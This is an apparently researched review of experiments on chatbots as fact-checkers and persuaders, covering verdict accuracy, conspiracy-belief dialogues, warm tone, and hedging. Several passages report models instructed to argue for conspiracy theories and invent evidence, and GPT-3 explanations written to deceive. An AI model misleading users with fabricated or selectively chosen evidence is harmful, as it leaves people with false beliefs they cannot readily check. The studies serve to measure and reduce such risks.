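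ChatGPT used similar reasoning when it was unsure about a false headline about a Trump voter wanting Taco Bell shut down for "being too Mexican". It said that someone with racist views might want this. That is a reason to find the story plausible, but not evidence that it happened. A reader could easily take it as partial confirmation.

The experiment doesn't show that human fact-checks are better than a chatbot's in general. The human ones were always right, began with a clear verdict, and included a judgment of whether the publisher could be trusted. The fact-check of a true CNN headline, for instance, described CNN as reputable and trustworthy. ChatGPT gave the right verdict on only 21 of 40 headlines, often in vague language. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed an attention check, more than half of the people in each belief group, so the results come from unusually careful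 readers.

### Does it matter whether people choose to look?

People who could reveal ChatGPT's answers opened an average of about 22 of the 40. About half opened nearly all the answers, and the others opened only a few.

People who opened an answer that correctly labeled a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left the answer closed. But the answer may not have caused the difference. People may have looked mainly when they already believed a headline and wanted confirmation. Some may also have said yes to everything, including the offer of a fact-check. This would fit the finding that people who opened an answer were 29 to 39 points more willing to share the headline, regardless of ChatGPT's verdict.

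Any comparison between people who ask a chatbot about a rumor and people who don't has the same problem, because the two groups probably held different beliefs beforehand. The random assignment is more informative, and it showed that merely offering people ChatGPT's answers made almost no difference to their discernment.

### Verdicts that people asked for on X

For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected 1,671,841 requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Most were about politics, economics and current events. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

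The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary users did in earlier studies.

When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false. The remaining third were milder disagreements. If we leave those out, the chatbots agreed about 79% of the time, close to the four in five that Wack and Warren found.

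Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Since fact-checkers often disagreed among themselves, a chatbot's disagreement with one of them isn't necessarily a mistake. The versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface did better than the one answering users on X, and they agreed with fact-checkers about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another, with no statistically significant difference. Someone who asks Grok on X may therefore get a worse answer than the company's models can provide.

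The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. This is a much better result than ChatGPT's in 2023. However, this comparison with professional fact-checks is less direct than the earlier one with human fact-checks, because the other studies used different claims and participants.

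These benefits may not extend to the first hours of a news story. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against relying on it for fast-moving news.

Chatbots may also lead people to write fewer corrections. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch to estimate how active Community Notes would have been without it. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than estimated. Other changes at X could have contributed. But if Grok did cause the decline, it left fewer of the human corrections that it sometimes relies on for its own answers.

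### What do people do with a newer chatbot's verdicts?

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2023 experiment. Its two studies tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 705 Americans. Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot at least one question about each headline, and then rated that headline again. Half the headlines were true, and all had appeared within the previous six months.

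The chatbot began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and had to cite at least three sources. One version searched left-leaning news outlets and the other searched right-leaning ones, and both also consulted fact-checking sites where possible. The left-leaning version gave the correct verdict on 88% to 91% of the headlines and the right-leaning version on 80% to 91%, depending on the study and whether the headlines were true.

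The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict:

| Verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts helped with true headlines at least as much as with false ones. This held for true headlines that fact-checkers had investigated, which people initially trusted slightly less than ordinary news reports. A chatbot can correct unwarranted doubt by confirming such claims.

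An "Unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in true headlines considerably in the first study but raised it slightly in the second. It lowered trust in false headlines in both studies.

The chatbot's effect is probably somewhat smaller than all of these changes. No separate group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, and people may feel they should change their answer when a researcher gives them new information and repeats the question. The researchers also took the false headlines from fact-checking sites, so a verdict was usually available online.

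### Why are the later results better?

Better accuracy explains part of the improvement. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct verdict on 88% of headlines and the wrong one on the rest. If people react as they did in the first study by He and colleagues, the gap in trust between true and false headlines grows by about 1.3 points on the five-point scale. If they react as they did in the second study, it grows by about 1.6 points.

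If the same people had received ChatGPT's mix of verdicts from 2023, with "unsure" counted as "Unverifiable", the gap would have grown by only about 0.3 points with the first set of reactions and 0.9 with the second. Less accurate verdicts would therefore have removed much but not all of the benefit. The 2023 experiment found no benefit, so people must also have responded differently to correct verdicts.

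The way the answers were presented could be one reason. GPT-5.1's answers started with a one-word verdict and linked to articles. The older ChatGPT often replied only that it wasn't aware of any credible reports, and advised readers to check for themselves. Participants in the newer study also had to ask a question of their own, which may have made them pay more attention to the answer.

The claims also differed. A fact-check can change more minds about a recent political story than about a lawsuit against the founding fathers, so in this respect the newer headlines are the better guide to plausible rumors. But it was easier to find out whether those headlines were true than it would be for a rumor that nobody has investigated, so the newer results probably overstate how much a chatbot would help with such a rumor.

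Letting people choose their chatbot seems to matter less. In the second study by He and colleagues, correct verdicts changed trust slightly more when people picked the left- or right-leaning chatbot themselves than when the researchers assigned one. But everyone had to use a chatbot on every headline, whereas outside an experiment, people who distrust chatbots may never ask one.

### When the explanation is convincing but wrong

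Overreliance is easiest to measure when researchers know which of a chatbot's answers are wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool others. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

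Some participants got no help. Others read ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, or both. A further group read two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The single explanation reached the right answer for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly:

| What people saw | When GPT-3.5 was right | When GPT-3.5 was wrong |
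|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with no help. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than with no help, and they spent about as long on it as on a correct one.

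Whether a chatbot helps more than reading the sources therefore depends on how often it is right. If $q$ is the share of claims it gets right, a reader's expected accuracy is

$$A=q\,A_{\text{right}}+(1-q)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the reader's accuracy on the claims that the chatbot gets right and wrong. With the figures in the table, the explanation beats the passages only if the chatbot is right more than about 70% of the time. At 90%, readers would be right on about 82% of claims with the explanation and 77% with the passages. At 60%, the passages would win, by 69% to 66%.

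With only 16 people in each group, these figures are rough. The calculation also assumes that readers would react to a better chatbot's mistakes in the same way. But it shows why a tool that helps with settled claims can do harm with new ones, where it is more likely to be wrong. Readers may also have no good passages to consult instead when a rumor is new.

Showing both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation. It also made them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right, because they had to choose between two persuasive arguments. Si and colleagues found that showing both sides had no significant advantage over reading the passages alone.

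People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled a claim about a man's death and burial false, but its explanation included details that confirmed the claim. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes this obvious, which would make their remaining errors harder to notice.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the verdict. In the preregistered experiment, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements, saw an AI verdict, and could then revise their ratings. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an older model, wrote several explanations for each statement, and the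 researchers kept the best ones.

Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and wrong explanations added another 0.32. For true headlines, the paper's estimates are −1.72 for the verdict and a further −0.72 for the explanation. Explanations can contain true details that make a false claim more plausible. One supported an invented Planned Parenthood announcement with details of a nationwide bus tour.

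People who did well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were no better protected against wrong explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a topic were more likely than others to accept a false headline when it came with a wrong explanation. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict.

The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, is less secure. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They measured how far people moved from their first rating, and people who already lean toward the right answer have less room to move toward it than away from it. The trivia results also call for some caution, because the paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement in one of its examples. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the supposedly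 deceptive explanation gave the correct color.

Later studies confirm that much better models can also mislead people. A study by He and colleagues found that wrong verdicts from GPT-5.1 lowered trust in true headlines about as much as correct verdicts raised it. For false headlines, wrong verdicts had a weaker effect than correct ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when researchers told chatbots to argue for or against conspiracy theories.

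### Does it matter which AI gives the verdict?

The same fact-check can affect people differently depending on which chatbot is named as its source. When Renault and colleagues told participants which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok, but not to Perplexity.

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a misconception about economic policy with ChatGPT. Portraying ChatGPT as politically biased made it less able to correct the misconception. Politicians who attack a chatbot as partisan could therefore make people less likely to believe its verdicts, whether right or wrong.

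Political slant mattered less in the experiment by He and colleagues, which used chatbots without famous names. Participants saw that one chatbot used outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, while the other used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Most people recognized the slant, but their trust in headlines usually changed by similar amounts whichever chatbot they used. The main exception was true headlines that went against a person's politics. When a chatbot confirmed one of these, trust rose less if the person saw the chatbot as politically distant than if it seemed more moderate.

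When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This did little harm here, because both chatbots were usually right and both had to consult fact-checking sites. If no fact-checker has covered a rumor, the two might find different reports and reach different verdicts, and each user would see only their chosen chatbot's verdict.

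## Does a conversation with a chatbot move undecided people toward the truth?

A conversation lets people explain why they find a claim convincing and lets the chatbot respond to those reasons, which a one-shot verdict does not. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) introduced a method for studying this that many later experiments reuse. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory with facts that addressed their reasons, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic. Everyone then rated their sentence again.

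The conversations about the theory lowered belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

Costello and colleagues later found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that their public dataset contained extra rows, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. They had originally counted 2,190 believers, but their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, released in September 2026, covers 2,044. The drop in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science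 flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### Which part of the conversation matters?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed the conversation one feature at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory each had one version of the conversation:

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
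| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| People know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the person's evidence | 13.3 |
| People rate their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI argues without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

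Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect, so friendliness or length could still have a smaller effect. The last version also removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so it doesn't show which of them influence people.

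The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth is necessary. The full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8, and an unrelated conversation lowered it by 1.4. The single message therefore achieved most of the effect. But most people still leaned toward their theory even after the full conversation, and only 23% of those who started above 50 ended below it.

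A tailored answer seems to work better than just saying a claim is false. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations that addressed each person's claim lowered their confidence in it more than a statement that it was incorrect.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a similar effect when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so people were not simply deferring to a machine. In *Just the Facts*, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the conversations also changed the minds of people who had little trust in it.

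If chatbots persuade people mainly with evidence, they might be less persuasive when the claim is false. But people can't easily tell real evidence from invented evidence during a conversation.

### Can a chatbot talk undecided people into a false belief?

People who ask about a rumor are often undecided, unlike the committed believers in those experiments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues studied 3,996 Americans. To take part, each had to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate it between 25 and 75. The theories ranged from a faked moon landing to the much more plausible idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The researchers randomly instructed the AI to argue for or against each person's theory. They could compare the two directions fairly because everyone started out undecided.

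The first of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The average rating started at 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it. The difference in size between the two shifts was not statistically significant. Half of the conversations lasted about five minutes or less.

Large shifts toward disbelief were more common than large shifts toward belief. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward disbelief, compared with 7% who moved that far toward belief when it argued in favor. Arguments in favor persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and a smaller number largely abandoned a theory after hearing the arguments against it.

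People also rated the AI that argued for the theory more highly. They gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against it. They said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and they reported a larger increase in trust in AI. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Users' impressions of how informative and fair a chatbot was are therefore a poor guide to whether it was right.

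Afterward, the researchers told people that the AI might have misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. One person in the second experiment began at 49% belief in the theory that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior, rose to 99% after the AI argued for it, and fell to 10% after the correction. People could change their minds again, which is encouraging, but the correction came immediately, from a model that had the whole earlier conversation. People misled by a chatbot at home usually get no such correction.

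### Does telling the chatbot to be accurate help?

The second experiment used the standard version of GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. In the third, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. An AI model with web search checked the factual claims that supported the assigned side:

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief when told to argue for | Belief when told to argue against | False claims when told to argue for |
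|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | +4.55 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction reduced the AI's power to promote the theories by almost two-thirds, without significantly weakening its arguments against them.

The average rise in belief dropped from 11.9 to 4.55 points for two reasons, which contributed roughly equally. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI argued for the theory less effectively, raising belief by just under 8 points. An instruction to be accurate therefore doesn't fully protect people, because an AI can still mislead them by choosing which true facts to present.

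The fourth experiment compared four newer models with their normal safeguards. The researchers told each model which side to take and allowed it to invent evidence. These are the results when they told it to argue for the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
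| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%. This shows a capable model can resist an instruction to mislead people. But almost all of the theories were false, so a model that opposed every conspiracy theory, including the true ones, would have looked just as good.

Models that made false claims more often weren't more persuasive. Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's or Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief at least as much.

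In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When the researchers told the AI to argue in favor, the share willing to post in support fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory anyway. With each of the other three models, that share rose by less than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can hurt their reputation. A chatbot that wrongly endorses a rumor may therefore mislead its user without doing as much to spread the rumor. However, participants did not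 actually publish their posts.

### What if the chatbot chooses its own side?

In these experiments, the researchers decided what the AI would argue. They checked the theories and found 91% false and 2% true, so the AI almost always moved people toward the truth when it argued against a theory and away from it when it argued for one. The experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot can be, not how good its advice is when someone asks an ordinary question.

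To estimate the effect of ordinary advice, we also need to know how often a chatbot picks the right side. Suppose it always takes a side, picks the right one for a share $q$ of claims, and moves people by $d$ points either way. The average movement toward the truth is then

$$q\,d-(1-q)\,d=d\,(2q-1)$$

If $d$ is 12 points, roughly its value in the first two experiments, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time moves people 9.6 points toward the truth on average. One that is right 60% of the time moves them 2.4 points, and one that is right half the time doesn't help. The accuracy instruction seems to make the chatbot less convincing when it is wrong, which would make the benefit somewhat larger. The calculation also assumes that arguments for true claims are as persuasive as arguments against false ones, which these experiments could not test.

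A persuasive chatbot doesn't necessarily leave people well calibrated. In the first experiment, about nine in ten of the theories were false, but people still gave theirs an average rating of about 43 after the AI had argued against them. The 12-point drop was too small for claims like these, but the same drop would leave people too doubtful of an open rumor with a 55% chance of being true.

Experiments in which people use a chatbot with no assigned side are closer to ordinary use. Luettgau and colleagues ran one with true and false political statements and found that a chatbot improved people's ability to tell them apart about as much as a web search did. In Wang's (2026) *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, American adults used ordinary ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. How credible they found the information depended mainly on their own backgrounds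 and views. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed the subject or already knew ChatGPT tended to find it more credible, as did younger people. This fits the idea that people judge a neutral answer partly by their prior beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the conversations made those beliefs more accurate.

### Conversations about events that are still unfolding

Most of the theories in these experiments were old, so the AI could draw on years of investigation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations about two recent shootings. The first experiment ran 3 to 11 days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The second ran 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September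 2025, when somewhat more was known. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, were Americans who held or leaned toward a conspiracy theory about the event.

Some participants discussed their theory with a Gemini model that the researchers had told to argue against it. Others read 15 facts with sources, or chatted about whether cats or dogs make better companions. The conversation about the theory lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the pet chat in the first experiment and 7.5 points more in the second. The list of facts lowered belief by only about one point more than the pet chat.

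With less evidence available after the attempt on Trump, the AI relied less on facts and reasoning than in conversations about older theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked people questions, and encouraged them to rely on credible sources. Costello and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs were not yet firm and that they had little evidence for them. On this account, pointing out how little evidence they had may have been enough, despite the finding that conversations work through evidence.

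People can reasonably become less confident in a theory after realizing that they have no evidence for it. But a chatbot could point out the same lack of evidence for a true claim before any evidence had come out. The researchers told the AI to oppose every theory and did not test it on any events that had turned out to be real conspiracies. They acknowledge this problem and hope that the method would fail against a real conspiracy if evidence of it were available, but for an unverified claim, that evidence may not exist yet.

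Ordinary rumors often turn out to be true, as Zubiaga and colleagues found with breaking news, so an assistant that argued against every rumor would often move people away from the truth.

In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the AI also made the serious mistake of telling people that Kirk had not been murdered. Leaving these conversations out did not substantially change the immediate results, but they show that a model can confidently deny a real event that happened after its training.

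A chatbot can also ask questions instead of taking a side. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* tested one that prompted conspiracy believers to think about the uncertainties in their beliefs, and their conviction weakened. This approach suits unverified claims better, because the chatbot doesn't need to know the answer. But it could also make people doubt true claims, and a test on conspiracy theories alone can't show whether it does.

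### Does a friendly tone make wrong answers more convincing?

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared set, and it always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant had a more conversational style.

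Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage people to check the answers. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it, some could choose whether to click, and some had no way to check. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When people could check, nearly half did. Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so the button may not explain all of the difference in trust. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also helps people accept correct answers.

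Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested correct answers as well as wrong ones. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were correct, and three were wrong but plausible. For example, the chatbot might say that Venezuela has the second-highest plant diversity in South America, when the correct answer is Colombia. About half the participants saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or use other chatbots.

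People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. This overreliance persisted even though checking was easy. Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer, even correct ones, and others never checked.

Given these findings, a warm style does not seem worth a loss of accuracy. In *Just the Facts*, versions of the AI that informed instead of persuading, or that kept their answers short, built much less rapport than the standard version but lowered belief in conspiracy theories about as much. A chatbot with good evidence may therefore be almost as persuasive when it is less friendly, while a friendly tone can make its mistakes more convincing. But the comparison is indirect, because the experiments used different questions and measured tone differently.

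How people check a claim may also matter. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more likely to answer correctly, while those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. The participants chose their own sources, so the result doesn't prove that asking another chatbot helps. The questions also had answers that a second chatbot could find, whereas with a new rumor, both chatbots may rely on the same unconfirmed report.

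## Does it help when a chatbot says it is unsure?

A chatbot that says it is unsure might stop people from accepting its mistakes, but it might also make them doubt its correct answers. A hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones and readers respond to it.

Suppose a chatbot hedges a share $h_W$ of its wrong answers and a share $h_R$ of its right ones. A hedge makes people $d_W$ points less likely to accept a wrong answer and $d_R$ points less likely to accept a right one. The gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones then grows by

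$$h_W\,d_W-h_R\,d_R$$

If a hedge always lowers acceptance by 25 percentage points, a chatbot that hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 5. This widens the gap between how often people accept right and wrong answers by 10 points. If the chatbot hedges half of each, people accept fewer answers overall, but the gap stays the same.

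A chatbot that hedges in the wrong places can still help if its hedges prompt people to check its answers. Checking exposes wrong answers and confirms right ones, so it reduces acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. But this works only when people have something to check against, which they usually lack for an unverified claim.

### Hedging the right answers by mistake

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle to study hedges. A person sees a pattern made of four pieces, while an AI sees 24 similar pieces but not the pattern. The person describes a piece, and the AI chooses one and places it. If the person asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the AI may place the wrong one without the person noticing.

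In the experiment, 210 people in the United Kingdom read recorded exchanges between a person and GPT-4.1. They judged the AI's moves from the person's side and said whether they would accept each move or step in. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Five groups saw different versions of the exchanges:

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
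| AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The original messages often just repeated the instruction, and people who read them could not tell right moves from wrong ones. An accurate description helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for.

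In the third version, the researchers used their knowledge of the answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. People who saw these hedges did about as well as people who could see the board.

A real chatbot has to hedge without being told which of its answers are wrong. In the fourth version, hedges appeared when GPT-4.1 had spread its stated confidence widely across the available pieces. Of these hedges, 69% were on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well.

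Acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they came with a hedge, while acceptance of errors dropped only from 57% to 41%. These figures are rough, because the drop for errors wasn't statistically significant and the researchers didn't test the drop for right moves separately. Overall, people who saw the model's own hedges were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw only the descriptions, and they may have been worse.

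Like someone asking about a rumor, the participants had to judge an answer without seeing the facts behind it. However, the task involved puzzle pieces rather than rumors, and the participants judged recordings instead of working with the AI themselves.

### "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear"?

The wording of a hedge may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong.

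One group saw no hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge said nothing about whether an answer was right. Everyone could look things up online. The table shows how often people answered correctly:

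| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure" | 90% | 48% | 73% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear" | 89% | 40% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% | 74% |

First-person hedges made people more accurate even though the researchers had placed them at random. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. People reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. The AI was wrong half the time, and people who saw its first-person hedges still did no better than people who had no AI.

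The improvement with impersonal hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the experiment doesn't show that first-person hedges work better. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the AI more (from 85% to 71%) than the first-person hedge did (from 80% to 73%).

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the search engine. People who saw these hedges rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot may therefore have a reason to avoid effective hedges.

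### What readers think the model knows

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and these may hold useful information about its reliability that readers can't see. Researchers can use them to measure the model's internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with readers' impressions. In the experiments, 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

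The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. So the models had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

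Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with answers that had no explanation, which was not a meaningful difference. A chatbot that writes three paragraphs about a rumor may therefore seem more reliable than one that writes a sentence, even if neither has found any evidence.

People were most confident in answers that began with "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a chatbot's wording matched its internal confidence by looking only at the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

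However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

This limitation matters less for an unverified claim, because the reader doesn't need to find another answer. If the evidence supports a 60% chance that the bakery is closing, someone who lowers their belief from 90% to 60% has improved their judgment.

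### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

A chatbot could also show its confidence outside the text of its answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. The answer was right or wrong. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a comment on whether sources agreed.

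On average, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The effect was small and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so the ratings show that people respond to such signals, but not whether accurate signals would help them.

After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. But someone who asks about an unresolved rumor doesn't find out whether the answer was right, so a misleading first impression could last much longer than in the experiment.

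People also disagree about what a chatbot's stated confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer. Someone who believes this could mistake "85% confident" about a rumor for confirmation.

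More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with scores for the arguments for and against it, or red shading on words the model was less sure of. Participants could also open links or search the web.

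None of the formats made people significantly more accurate. All four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information.

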